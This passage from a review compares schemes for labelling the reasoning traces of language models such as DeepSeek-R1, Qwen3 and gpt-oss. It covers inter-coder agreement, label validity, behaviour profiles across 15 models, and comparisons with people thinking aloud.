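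The third difficulty is that one piece of text may do several things. This was the main problem for Ozeki and colleagues, whose coders had to choose a single label (Formal, Everyday, Mixed or Undetermined) for an entire answer. In one case, the model had to decide whether "you ought to recycle the bottle" implies "you ought to recycle the bottle or incinerate it at home". The inference is valid in standard formal logic, but most people would reject it. The model mentioned the logical rule, objected that burning plastic at home is harmful, and answered no. One coder labelled the answer Everyday and the other labelled it Mixed.

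The coders had also recorded whether each answer explicitly used logical language, appealed to everyday interpretation, or stated uncertainty. When the researchers derived the label from these three yes-or-no judgments by a fixed rule, kappa for the reasoning model rose from 0.29 to 0.48. The coders had often noticed the same features but disagreed about how to combine them. For the non-reasoning model, kappa rose only from 0.15 to 0.19, so the coders disagreed about the features as well. With 34 answers from each model, all four figures are imprecise, and even 0.48 is low for a scheme with only a few labels.

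The schemes handle this problem differently. *ReasoningFlow* splits the sentence. Gandhi and colleagues ask about each of four behaviours separately, so a passage can count towards more than one. ThinkARM gives each unit one label and uses rules to settle doubtful cases, as do Yin and colleagues. Such rules can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, because they only ensure that everyone resolves the same doubt in the same way.

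### One passage under four schemes

The invented passage below shows how much the rules differ. An adult ticket costs $12, a child pays half, and the model must find the total for two adults and one child. It has just worked out the two amounts. Where a scheme's rules allow two labels, the table gives both.

| Sentence | Four stages | ThinkARM episodes | Four behaviours | *ReasoningFlow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
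| 1. "So the total is 24 + 6 = 30." | Bloom cycle | Implement | None | Conclusion |
| 2. "Wait, let me check." | Bloom or reconstruction cycle | Verify | Verification begins | Planning, with a "verify" edge from 1 |
| 3. "2 × 12 is 24, and half of 12 is 6." | Same cycle as 2 | Implement or Verify | Same verification | Reasoning, with an "execute" edge from 2 |
| 4. "That makes 30 again." | Same cycle as 2 | Implement or Verify | Same verification | Conclusion, with a "support" edge from 1 |
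| 5. "OK, that seems right." | Same cycle as 2 | Verify | Verification ends | Reflection, with a "positive" edge from 4 |
| 6. "Alternatively, suppose the child pays half of the adults' 24." | Reconstruction cycle | Explore | None | Assumption |

All four schemes allow for a check after sentence 1 and treat sentence 6 as separate from it, but they differ on how much of the passage counts as checking. A ThinkARM coder would label two to four of the six sentences Verify. GPT-4o-mini, counting the four behaviours, should find one verification, however long the check is. *ReasoningFlow* has no node label for checking and records it through the "verify" and "support" edges.

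In the four-stage taxonomy, sentence 2, like the first re-check in the robe trace, could be labeled as part of the bloom cycle or as a reconstruction cycle of its own. The passage has one reconstruction cycle under the first label and two under the second. The prompt that Marjanović and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists double-checking a possible error under reconstruction, so two is the better count.

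Sentence 6 is not backtracking under Gandhi's definition, because the model has not found an error or given up on its first answer. A coder who took the word "Alternatively" as a sign of a change of direction could easily count it as backtracking.

Percentages from different schemes are therefore not comparable, even when the labels have similar names. One study could report 10% verification and another 30% for the same traces.

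### Repeatable labels and valid ones

ThinkARM labels "Wait, let me check" as Verify, while *ReasoningFlow* labels it as Planning. Coders trained on either guide could label every such sentence identically and reach a kappa of 1. Their agreement would show that the label is repeatable, but it could not show which label, if either, is valid, meaning that it corresponds to a distinct process in the model.

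Li and colleagues cite differences in vocabulary between sentences with different labels as evidence that the labels capture real differences in behaviour. Verify sentences, for example, contain words of judgment such as "wrong" and "helpful", while Monitor sentences contain words such as "confusing" and "messy". This evidence is weak because GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading those same words, using a guidebook of definitions and examples. The vocabularies would differ even if the reasoning model were doing the same thing when it wrote both kinds of sentence.

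A label can also describe the apparent purpose of a passage correctly and still be misleading about its effect. Marjanović and colleagues give an example in which R1 multiplies 420,107,355 by 931,062,128. It reaches the correct product, 391,146,047,934,751,440, and then tries to confirm it by adding two partial results:

391,020,000,000,000,000 + 126,047,934,751,440

R1 misaligns the digits, writing the second number directly after the first six digits of the other, and gives 391,020,126,047,934,751,440 as its final answer. Coders would probably agree that this passage is a check, but in it R1 replaced a correct answer with one about a thousand times too large.

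The programming studies limit their claims to the text of the traces. Huang and colleagues write that their labels describe what the text does, and that a segment labelled Verification does not show that the model "internally checked the solution". Yin and colleagues treat their patterns as regularities in the traces, not as direct evidence of hidden mechanisms. A model could settle on an answer early and then write a check that has no influence on it, and two coders would still have no reason to disagree about how to label that check.

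Repeatability still matters for validity, because inconsistent labels can hide a real relationship. If coders often confuse checks with plans, and only checks help a model reach the right answer, the measured benefit of checking will be too small. The lower the agreement between coders, the less a researcher can conclude from finding no link between a label and correct answers.

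## Whether the schemes carry over to other models and tasks

A scheme's labels may be usable on another model's text even when that text shows a different pattern from R1's. Li and colleagues report that, using ThinkARM's labels, GPT-5 agreed with human coders on 86% of test sentences from reasoning models and 89% of those from non-reasoning models, so the labels work on both kinds of text. But Explore sentences make up 9% of R1's text on olympiad problems and less than 3% of GPT-4o's.

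### The four stages in Qwen3 and gpt-oss

Marjanović and colleagues tried their taxonomy on two open models released after R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They gave both models problems from MATH-500 and printed both traces for one problem, which defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The answer is 2 + 5/3 + 1 = 14/3.

Qwen3's trace reads much like one of R1's. It restates the question, calculates the three values one at a time and adds them. After "Wait, is that right?" it repeats the addition, recalculates each value and adds them again over a common denominator. The trace continues past "I think that's it" with another check of the numerators and denominators for a sign error. The gpt-oss text contains only the three calculations and the sum.

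Measurements support the comparison for Qwen3. As with R1, reconstruction cycles make up most of its text, and later cycles tend to be shorter, with occasional long ones. Its traces are longer than R1's, and the bloom cycle takes up a larger share of them. The presence of all four stages is weaker evidence of similarity, because the annotation rules require three of them.

Marjanović and colleagues report no stage lengths for gpt-oss. They base their conclusion that it reasons very differently on example traces, and this example is a poor test. The problem is easy, so a model might skip re-checking here but still do it on a harder one. The text is also a neatly typeset solution with a boxed answer, which reasoning models usually write after their trace. If it is the final answer, the comparison is not evidence of how gpt-oss reasons.

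The team did measure the length of gpt-oss's traces. For each AIME problem, they rescaled the lengths of a model's traces from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest). For both new models, as for R1, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. If gpt-oss really has no reconstruction cycles, too much reconsideration can't explain why its longest traces are less accurate.

### The same local steps in different amounts

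*ReasoningFlow* reaches a different conclusion, that R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss write structurally similar traces. Its evidence comes from 252 questions in competition mathematics, science and debate. The team broke each graph into triplets, which consist of two connected steps and the edge between them. A Reasoning step with a "verify" edge to a Planning step, for example, is the start of a check. They calculated the share of each type of triplet in a model's graphs and compared models by Jensen–Shannon divergence:

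divergence = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Here p and q are the shares of one type of triplet in the two models, m is the average of p and q, and the sums run over all types. The result is zero if the two models have identical shares.

The divergence between R1 and QwQ was 0.010, compared with 0.083 between their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B. For scale, if there were only two types of triplet and the logarithms were to base 2, a divergence of 0.010 would mean that one model used them in a ratio of 56 to 44 and the other in a ratio of 44 to 56. For 0.083, the ratios would be about 67 to 33 and 33 to 67.

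Despite this similarity, the models could differ greatly in reconstruction cycles, because shares don't reflect trace length. A trace with 40 steps and two checks can have the same shares as one with 400 steps and 20 checks. Triplets also don't show where a trace's checks occur. The reasoning models averaged 19 local verifications and six global ones per trace. A model could keep making local checks, stop at its first answer, and have no reconstruction cycles. The two studies also used different problems, and most of those in *ReasoningFlow* are much harder than the printed example from MATH-500.

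Another measurement in *ReasoningFlow* does set gpt-oss apart. The team traced each erroneous step forward along the edges to see whether it fed into a final answer. On the science questions, 86% of R1's errors and 83% of QwQ's did not, compared with 75% of gpt-oss's. On AIME the figures were 89%, 80% and 64%, although gpt-oss made only 61 errors there. A model that explores fewer dead ends would produce this result, but the measure is not a clean indicator of exploration, since DeepSeek-V3's figure on AIME was 90%.

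Most likely, gpt-oss takes the same kinds of local steps as R1 but makes fewer detours. Dividing its AIME traces into the four stages would test this directly.

### Profiles of 15 models

ThinkARM offers the widest comparison, because Li and colleagues applied the same eight labels to 15 models on the same 100 olympiad problems. The table shows 13 of the models. The last column gives the share of a model's text that would need a different label for its profile to match R1's. It is calculated from the published profiles as half the sum of the absolute differences from R1 across the eight labels.

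| Model | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify | Average tokens | Difference from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace and answer** | | | | | | |
| R1 | 30.8% | 36.4% | 9.2% | 10.2% | 9,250 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.9% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 11.4% | 9,897 | 7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.8% | 36.5% | 12.2% | 12.0% | 8,831 | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 9,598 | 7% |
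| Phi-4-Reasoning | 27.8% | 37.5% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 9,957 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 25.6% | 36.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12,931 | 6% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.5% | 35.7% | 14.0% | 11.1% | 12,504 | 7% |
| **No trace** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13.0% | 65.8% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2,649 | 34% |
| Phi-4 | 15.7% | 64.1% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 1,316 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 40.8% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 690 | 21% |
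| **Trace hidden, answer only** | | | | | | |
| o1-mini | 23.0% | 42.0% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 563 | 23% |
| o3-mini | 31.9% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 1,027 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.0% | 52.3% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 2,290 | 17% |

The models with readable traces have very similar profiles, even though the smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and R1 has 671 billion. Qwen3-32B's profile differs from R1's by 6% when it writes a trace and by 34% when reasoning is turned off, mainly because two thirds of its text then consists of calculations.

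In the table, Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen3 and QwQ are about as close to R1 as the three distilled models are, though DeepSeek didn't distill them from R1. Any reasoning model might have ended up with roughly this profile on these problems, so the table doesn't support Li and colleagues' more specific conclusion that distillation passes on the structure of reasoning as well as the answers.

### Easy problems separate the models

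The resemblance is weaker on easier questions. On 50 problems from GSM8K, Li and colleagues found that Verify made up 56% of Qwen3-32B's text with reasoning on, compared with 8% of R1's. By the measure in the table, the difference between the two profiles rises from 6% to 50%. They suggest that Qwen3 checks more, relative to its other work, when a solution is easy to carry out. If the 56% figure pools the tokens from all 50 responses, as the olympiad figures do, a few traces stuck in repeated checking could also account for much of it.

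R1 also differed from its distilled models on easy problems in *Cognitive Flow*, a study by Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025). They gave 748 multiple-choice mathematics questions at three levels to R1, three models distilled from it, and QwQ-32B. QwQ was the control because it has the same architecture and size as one of the distilled models but developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning.

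DeepSeek-V3 proposed a set of labels for each level after reading 1,000 steps from R1's traces. A smaller annotator model then labelled every step in all five models' traces. For each label, the researchers calculated how often each of the others came next, and compared these transitions with R1's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the probability of a transition in R1 and q is its probability in the other model. Suppose R1 goes from a calculation to a check 40% of the time and to a conclusion 60%. A model with 35% and 65% would have a divergence of about 0.005, while one with 5% and 95% would have 0.56.

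| Level | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 1.615 | 1.827 | 1.356 | 0.268 |
| High school | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| College | 0.423 | 0.783 | 0.293 | 0.260 |

On high-school problems, all four models move between steps much as R1 does. On elementary problems, the distilled models diverge sharply from R1, but QwQ does not. The distilled models used about 20% fewer tokens for verification than R1 on these problems.

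Matos and colleagues argue that imitation produces a fragile copy of R1's style, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model learn for itself that checking helps. The result fits this account but has other possible explanations. The distilled models were trained on text from an earlier checkpoint, and R1 itself then went through another round of reinforcement learning. Some of the gap may therefore come from changes made to R1 after that text was generated.

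The method may also exaggerate the gap. Matos and colleagues split traces at blank lines, so a model that formats easy solutions differently will have different steps and transitions. The divergence is also very sensitive to transitions that R1 makes often and another model almost never makes. Even so, QwQ's results suggest that a small model can reproduce R1's pattern on easy problems. The researchers compressed QwQ and the distilled model of the same size in the same way, so compression probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

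### Recognisable styles

A program can tell reasoning models apart despite their similarity on difficult problems. Chen and colleagues trained LOT on pairs of models and asked it to identify which model produced each unseen trace. It was right 80 to 100% of the time when the models differed substantially in size, base model or speciality, compared with 50% for guessing.

LOT could often tell models apart when they differed only in size. It separated traces by the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from those by Qwen3-32B with 80 to 93% accuracy, even though the smaller model had learned from the larger one's output. Telling models apart was harder when they were closer in size or shared a base model, as QwQ-32B and an R1-distilled Qwen model do.

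Accuracies for individual pairs are less certain than they look. The AIME test set, for instance, had only 15 questions, with one trace per model for each, so a single mistake would lower a pair's accuracy by more than three percentage points.

Models can perform equally well but reason differently. In one test, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B each correctly predicted the output of about 98% of the Python programs. Qwen3 spent more steps running through the code with various inputs, while QwQ wrote more about the input parameters and how they affect the result.

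A small difference in how often two models write a certain kind of sentence is enough to tell them apart if their traces are long. Suppose both models write traces of 500 sentences, and 10% of the first model's sentences are labelled Verify, compared with 13% of the second's. A trace would contain an average of 50 Verify sentences if it came from the first model and 65 if it came from the second. If the labels were independent of one another, the count would typically vary by about seven from trace to trace. Attributing every trace with more than 57 Verify sentences to the second model, and the rest to the first, would then be right about 85% of the time.

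If sentences were counted only as Verify or other, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two models would be 0.0016, about a sixth of the figure for R1 and QwQ, which *ReasoningFlow* cites as evidence of similarity. Real sentences are not independent, and the amount of checking depends on the problem, so a single label would work less well in practice. But LOT combines many categories, chosen because they distinguish the two models. Its accuracy is therefore compatible with the models sharing a structure.

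### What the models have in common

A pattern shared by several models is weak evidence about reasoning models in general if they all learned it from the same text. The distilled models are known to have a common source, but it is uncertain whether R1, QwQ and gpt-oss do. *ReasoningFlow* describes their later training data only as "potentially non-overlapping".

Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview dates from 2024, before R1's release, and it already re-checked its work in the problem about the moving wave source, so copying from R1 cannot fully explain the habits the models share. These habits could have an older common source. DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "wait" before any reinforcement learning, and other developers' base models have presumably learned from similar web pages. Rewarding correct answers may then strengthen the same habits in each model.

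The labelling could also make models look more alike. In most of these studies, a single annotator model codes every trace, so any distinction it tends to miss will be missing for all the models. A controlled test would train several models that differ only in data or training method, but Chen and colleagues say they lacked the computing power for this. They make no causal claims about size or base model because most of the developers have not fully disclosed their training methods.

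### How the task shapes the trace

The task affects the structure of a trace more than the model does, at least in *ReasoningFlow*. *ReasoningFlow* uses principal component analysis to place every combination of model and task on a two-dimensional map, where combinations with similar triplet shares lie close together. The main clusters correspond to tasks, though the map captures only about 61% of the variation.

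Mathematics traces contain more chains in which one inference leads directly to the next. Debate traces move from plan to plan as the model lists its arguments. Science traces more often reach the same conclusion twice, whereas repeated attempts at AIME problems produce more varied answers. The question format probably contributes to this difference, since the science questions are multiple-choice and AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

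*ReasoningFlow* could use one set of labels for all three tasks because labels such as "inference", "plan" and "assumption" are general enough to apply to both chemistry and a debate about flag burning. Researchers who study a single field often write a new codebook to capture distinctions that general labels miss.

For programming, Yin and colleagues defined eight actions based on earlier studies, several of which are close to categories in the older schemes. Problem understanding resembles Marjanović's problem definition, verification resembles Schoenfeld's Verify, and meta-reasoning resembles Monitor. Knowledge retrieval corresponds to part of Analyze. Solution design and implementation planning cover work that would mostly fall under Plan or Analyze in ThinkARM, and code construction is a specialised form of Implement. The auxiliary action covers supporting remarks. Exploration and backtracking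 have no labels of their own, so a change of approach would appear only as a return to solution design.

The team coded 3,376 traces from the updated R1 and its 8-billion-parameter distilled model, then looked for sequences of actions that were common in one programming task and rare in the other three. The table gives the figures for R1. Other actions may come between the ones listed, except in the second row.

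| Task | Characteristic sequence | Traces for this task | Traces for the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Understanding, design, planning, verification | 91.4% | 17.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Understanding, then verification and meta-reasoning | 45.9% | 2.2% |
| Debugging | Design or planning, code construction, verification | 68.1% | 21.5% |
| Translating code | Understanding, design, planning, code construction | 36.5% | 9.5% |

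More than 95% of the traces include problem understanding, but what follows differs by task. The distilled model showed the same four patterns in longer traces. When predicting a program's output, for example, it wrote more than twice as much as R1. Yin and colleagues rightly treat this agreement as consistency within one model family rather than independent confirmation.

The second row of the table also shows that a label's meaning can change in a new task. To predict a program's output, a model has to track the variables' values line by line. Yin and colleagues call this "state tracing", and their codebook evidently counts much of it as verification. ThinkARM would usually label the same calculations Implement, because they produce the answer. A high verification share on this task therefore doesn't mean that the model is re-checking a result, as R1 does in the robe problem.

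The other programming studies also kept a category for checking and added more specific ones, such as diagnosis and Style Check. Ozeki and colleagues departed further from the older schemes by labelling whole answers to their logic questions instead of steps. Checking has carried over more consistently than any complete sequence of stages.

### Newer open models

Yin and colleagues also tested whether their programming patterns extend to two models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1. They summarised each trace with 57 numbers, such as the share of each action and how often one action follows another. They trained classifiers on R1's traces to identify which of the four tasks a trace came from, without access to the question or the final answer.

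The classifiers were right about 86% of the time on R1's own traces, compared with 25% for random guessing. Without retraining, they reached 83% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 84 to 85% on GLM-5.1. The GLM-5.1 result is better evidence of a general pattern than the match between R1 and its distilled model, because GLM-5.1 comes from a different developer.

Some of this success was easy to achieve because a model has to write code to translate a program but not to predict its output, so the share of code construction alone distinguishes some of the tasks. The shares of the main actions were among the most informative of the 57 numbers. The test establishes that R1 and the newer models adapt to these tasks in similar ways, but since the classifiers only had to tell the tasks apart, it does not establish that the newer models go through R1's stages or ruminate as much as R1 does.

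### What hidden traces rule out

ThinkARM covers 15 models, including three closed reasoning models (o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) for which Li and colleagues could code only the visible answers. They coded no more than 1% of this text as Explore, and the resulting profiles look more like those of non-reasoning models than like R1's.

That isn't evidence about the hidden reasoning, because open reasoning models also write tidy answers after long, repetitive traces. Someone who coded only R1's final answers could easily conclude that it seldom explores or reconsiders anything. The average of 563 tokens for o1-mini likewise covers only its answers.

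Marjanović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how far their findings apply to reasoning models in general, because they lack o1's traces. *ReasoningFlow* says other reasoning models will probably resemble the three it studied. But developers that hide their models' traces may also train those models differently, for example by putting less weight on readability. OpenAI hides the traces of its closed models, and its open model, gpt-oss, appears to differ more from R1 than Qwen3 or QwQ does.

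## Comparison with people thinking aloud

Several of these schemes use labels from studies of people, but that does not show that R1 reasons as people do. A fair comparison would require giving people and models the same problems and coding both sets of transcripts with the same scheme.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares LLM reasoning with that of 236 people who solved everyday problems aloud. Marjanović and colleagues compared R1 itself with people, but used published accounts of human problem solving and sentences known to confuse readers, not think-aloud recordings.

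### Twenty-eight elements

Li, Kargupta and colleagues drew on theories from cognitive science to list 28 "cognitive elements" in four groups.

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants (properties of any valid reasoning) | 4 | Logical coherence (no contradictions), compositionality (building complex ideas from simpler ones) |
| Meta-cognitive controls (choosing and monitoring an approach) | 5 | Self-awareness (judging what one knows and can do), goal management, evaluation (judging overall progress) |
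| Reasoning representations (ways of organising information) | 7 | Sequential, hierarchical and causal organisation |
| Reasoning operations (actions on that information) | 12 | Selective attention (picking out relevant details), verification (checking steps and conclusions), forward chaining (reasoning from known facts towards a goal) |

A child building a LEGO spaceship illustrates the elements. The child divides the ship into body, wings and cockpit (hierarchical organisation), tests whether two pieces hold together (verification) and goes back when a design fails (backtracking). Three of Gandhi's four behaviours appear in the list of elements under the same names. The fourth, subgoal setting, falls mainly under goal management and decomposition.

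OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the passages in each trace that show each element, and one passage could show several. It also scored each element's presence in the whole trace as 0 (absent), 1 (partially present) or 2 (present). The researchers had developed its instructions on a pilot set of human recordings. Two people scored those recordings, and the lower of their two scores became the reference.

The score stops at 2, so a trace with one clear check could score as high for verification as a trace with 20. The scheme is suited to testing whether people and models use the same kinds of reasoning, but it would barely capture R1's rumination.

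Longer traces tend to show more elements, so the researchers adjust each score for length:

corrected score = presence score × log(368) / log(number of words in the trace)

The correction leaves the score of the median trace, which has 368 words, unchanged. It raises a score of 2 to about 2.6 for a recording of 96 words and lowers it to 1.8 for one of 708. The researchers use the logarithm of length because each doubling of length adds a similar amount to a trace's total score. The correction removes the effect of length completely only if the total is proportional to the logarithm, which is a stronger condition.

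### The traces and the recordings

The current version of the study, from November 2026, covers 192,212 traces from 18 models. Most come from 16 text models, including R1, that attempted 10,597 problems ranging from algorithms to political dilemmas. One audio model contributed 4,660. The other 18,000 come from the eighteenth "model", which is a dataset of image problems with curated traces, many of which other models had refined.

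The comparison with people uses 30 new problems that need no specialist knowledge. Ten are story problems, which set a calculation in a short narrative. Ten are diagnosis-solution problems, in which the solver must work out what is wrong and propose a remedy. The last ten are case analyses, which involve competing interests and have no clearly defined goal.

The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and gave each a random selection of the problems. Participants solved an average of 5.7 problems while talking aloud, and software transcribed the recordings. After the researchers removed 19 transcripts that contained no attempt at reasoning, 1,346 remained, with a median length of 326 words. They also collected one trace per problem from each of 15 text models, for a total of 450 traces with a median length of 475 words.

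The comparison left out only one text model, R1, so its results apply to R1 only indirectly. Six of the 15 text models it included are distilled from R1, but Matos and colleagues found that distilled models can differ sharply from R1 on easy problems. R1 was the most accurate of the 16 text models in the large collection, at 84% against an average of 61%. It probably also writes more than the typical model in the comparison. Marjanović and colleagues found that its traces averaged 1,388 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words, on GSM8K's easy problems.

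Press reports describe the first version of the study, from November 2025, which had far less human data. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reports 54 human solutions and 171,485 traces from 17 models. It also describes how a person and R1 each approached a logic problem about a checkerboard. The person gave a short argument based on the pattern of colours. R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens, listing coordinates one by one and switching between hypotheses, before arriving at a similar abstraction.

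### Most elements appear more often in models

In the matched comparison, models show nearly every element that people show, and most elements score higher in the models. The table gives average corrected scores for seven elements. The last two columns show how the scores change between story problems and case analyses.

| Element | People | Models | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
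| Forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.69 | −0.72 | −0.64 |
| Hierarchical organisation | 0.34 | 0.90 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Abstraction | 0.49 | 0.79 | +0.48 | +0.50 |
| Backward chaining | 0.35 | 0.46 | +0.24 | +0.14 |
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| Verification | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation | 0.61 | 0.94 | −0.08 | −0.72 |

These results contradict part of the earlier press coverage. The Decoder reported that people use hierarchical organisation, causal networks, backward reasoning from the goal and reframing of the problem far more often than models do, and that they also use more abstraction. In the newer data, which has 25 times as many recordings and a new set of problems, models score higher on all of these. The claim that models lack these forms of reasoning therefore does not hold, at least for problems of this kind.

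Some of the models' lead comes from their higher success rate, because successful traces contain more elements in both groups. GPT-4.1 rated only 38% of the people's answers at least as good as a reference answer, while the published averages imply about 79% for the models. Among successful traces alone, the gap in forward chaining shrinks from 0.58 to 0.16, but the gap in hierarchical organisation falls only from 0.56 to 0.47. A group of experts might therefore have resembled the models more than these participants did in some respects.

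People score higher on self-awareness and on context awareness, which means attention to one's circumstances and to other people. One problem shows how such a difference can arise. It begins "You feel disconnected from a close friend" and describes a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. One participant concludes that the two friends communicate differently and explains that slow replies hurt because the participant values prompt ones. Olmo-3-7B, a small open reasoning model, reaches the same conclusion but writes about "the situation the user described".

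The wording can make a person imagine being hurt, but a model trained to help users will naturally read it as describing someone else's problem. Part of the difference in self-awareness may therefore come from how the problems address the solver. Problems about a third person would test this.

The self-awareness score also counts remarks about ability, such as a participant admitting they aren't good at this type of problem. GPT-4.1 would presumably also count the remark about low confidence in R1's robe trace, though that remark may reflect the conversational style DeepSeek selected for more than any assessment of R1's chances of success.

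### Monitoring on open-ended problems

People and models differ most clearly in how their self-monitoring changes with the type of problem. Models check steps and evaluate their progress much less on case analyses than on story problems, while people do so only slightly less. From story problems to case analyses, goal management rises by 0.08 in people but falls by 0.38 in models, and self-awareness rises by 0.12 in people but falls by 0.16 in models.

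Li, Kargupta and colleagues conclude that people monitor their own reasoning more when they are uncertain, whereas models do so when they can verify the answer. For example, a model can recalculate the total in a story problem but has nothing to recalculate in a dispute between colleagues. The researchers link this to training that rewards answers a program can check.

Their explanation of the models' behaviour is plausible, but story problems and case analyses differ in several ways. Testing the models on problems with no set procedure but an easily checked answer would help separate the effect of missing structure from the effect of answers being hard to check. Training on checkable answers also can't be the direct cause in DeepSeek's distilled models, which would have had to learn the behaviour from R1's traces.

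The conclusion about people is too broad. Of the five meta-cognitive controls, only goal management and self-awareness rise in people and fall in models as problems become more open-ended. Evaluation falls in both groups, while strategy selection and context awareness rise in both, but more in models. Goal management is still clearly present in 19% of the models' case analyses, compared with 11% of the people's. People keep up their monitoring better than models do on more open-ended problems, but they do not necessarily voice more of it.

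### Where the reasoning starts

Li, Kargupta and colleagues also report that models often start building a solution before working out which facts and constraints matter. To study order, they used the passages GPT-4.1 had marked to build graphs showing which elements follow, overlap or contain one another. In the large collection, forward chaining is the most common first element, starting 36% of traces for algorithmic problems and 45% of those for diagnosis-solution problems. The graphs most associated with success begin with selective attention instead.

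This result is compatible with the four-stage taxonomy, even though every trace in that taxonomy begins with a problem definition. R1 can restate a question in full without picking out the details that matter. Copying out the robe problem, for example, would count as a problem definition but would be weak evidence of selective attention.

The percentages describe only models. Li, Kargupta and colleagues compare them with older research in which expert problem solvers first looked for the principles underlying a problem, while novices worked from its surface features. Their own participants differ less from the models. On case analyses, selective attention is among the first three elements in the typical graphs for both people and models. The evidence is stronger for a difference between typical and successful model traces than for one between models and ordinary people.

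### Speech and text as evidence

The participants thought aloud because researchers asked them to, whereas training had shaped the models' traces to lead to correct answers. If a participant checks a sum silently, the recording doesn't include the check, so GPT-4.1 can't mark it.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues acknowledge that people thinking aloud leave some steps unsaid. These omissions could explain why most elements score lower in people. They cannot easily explain why self-awareness and context awareness score higher, so the researchers find these two exceptions more notable. Omissions also matter less when comparing scores between types of problem, because each group is compared with itself, unless people leave out more on one type than on another.

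The difference in length is unlikely to explain why models score more than twice as high as people in hierarchical organisation. At the median lengths of 326 and 475 words, the correction for length raises people's scores by about 2% and lowers the models' by about 4%. The correction would have to be far too small for length to account for the gap. A comparison of recordings and traces of equal length would settle the matter.

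GPT-4.1 applied the same rules to both groups, but the rules may not work equally well on both. The researchers refined the instructions on human recordings, so they could have missed errors specific to models' prose. On case analyses, GPT-4.1 found logical coherence clearly present in 99% of model traces and only 54% of human ones. The researchers suggest that language models may produce locally consistent text by default, even when the reasoning behind it fails. GPT-4.1 may also have marked people down for the broken sentences of ordinary speech, which automatic transcription can make worse.

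The researchers say it is unclear how far people's spoken reports or models' reasoning traces reflect the process that produced the answer. Psychologists addressed this by checking spoken reports against an independent record of the process, and Li, Kargupta and colleagues propose similar checks for individual elements in models.

### R1 and accounts of human problem solving

Marjanović and colleagues compared R1's four stages with six they took from the literature on human reasoning. In that account, people define the problem, may give a quick first answer, plan, carry out the plan while monitoring their progress, revise their approach if it fails, and verify the result.

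R1 rarely gives a quick first answer. It plans while it executes and verifies during its reconstruction cycles, rather than doing either in a separate stage. The researchers call this "System 1.5", between the fast, intuitive thinking that psychologists call System 1 and the slow, deliberate thinking they call System 2.

This comparison sets R1 against an idealised sequence of human reasoning rather than recordings of people. People also plan as they go, and even the LEGO example allows for a child who starts building without a plan. R1's mixture of planning and execution therefore departs from the textbook account, but not necessarily from what people do.

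People who monitor their own progress better tend to get better results, but R1's remarks about its confidence seem to be a poor predictor of whether it will stop reasoning, as in the robe trace. Marjanović and colleagues report no figures on this for either R1 or people.

A related test measured whether R1 could control the length of its reasoning. R1 was asked to solve AIME problems within budgets of between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens and to keep track of how many it had used. It wrote about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget, and raising the limit from 2,000 to 32,000 lengthened its responses by only 5%. This shows that R1 does not control the length of its reasoning on request, but models of this kind may still be capable of it, since R1 had no training in following a budget.

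Another difference appeared when R1 drew with text characters. It broke a house or a dog into sensible parts, but it seldom improved on a draft and usually started again. The final picture often differed from the last draft in the trace. When asked to show two balls colliding on a pool table, R1 worked through equations for their velocities, mostly correctly, but then drew the scene wrongly. A person would probably picture the collision and adjust a sketch, though the researchers did not test this. They also point out that a model may understand a scene better than it can draw it one character at a time.

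### Sentences that confuse people

In the closest comparison between R1 and human data, Marjanović and colleagues tested whether R1 produces longer traces for sentences that people find hard to read. They used trace length as a measure of effort.

The first experiment used 114 pairs of sentences from an earlier study of people and language models. Each pair has a garden-path sentence, such as "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion". Readers tend at first to take "the memo" as what the secretary typed. The pair also has a control with the same content in an easier order, such as "The memo neared completion while the secretary typed". Both sentences come with a question, in this case whether the secretary typed the memo. The right answer to both is "not necessarily".

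On average, R1 wrote about 200 to 300 more tokens for garden-path sentences. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times and found a clear difference each time, with 95% confidence intervals ranging from 120–284 tokens in the lowest run to 208–397 in the highest.

DeepSeek-R1 also tended to produce longer traces for the items that people answered less accurately. Spearman's rank correlation between trace length and human accuracy was −0.54 for garden-path sentences and −0.60 for controls. A correlation of −1 would mean that items people found harder always had longer traces. People had only five seconds to answer, so their accuracy was fairly low in both conditions.

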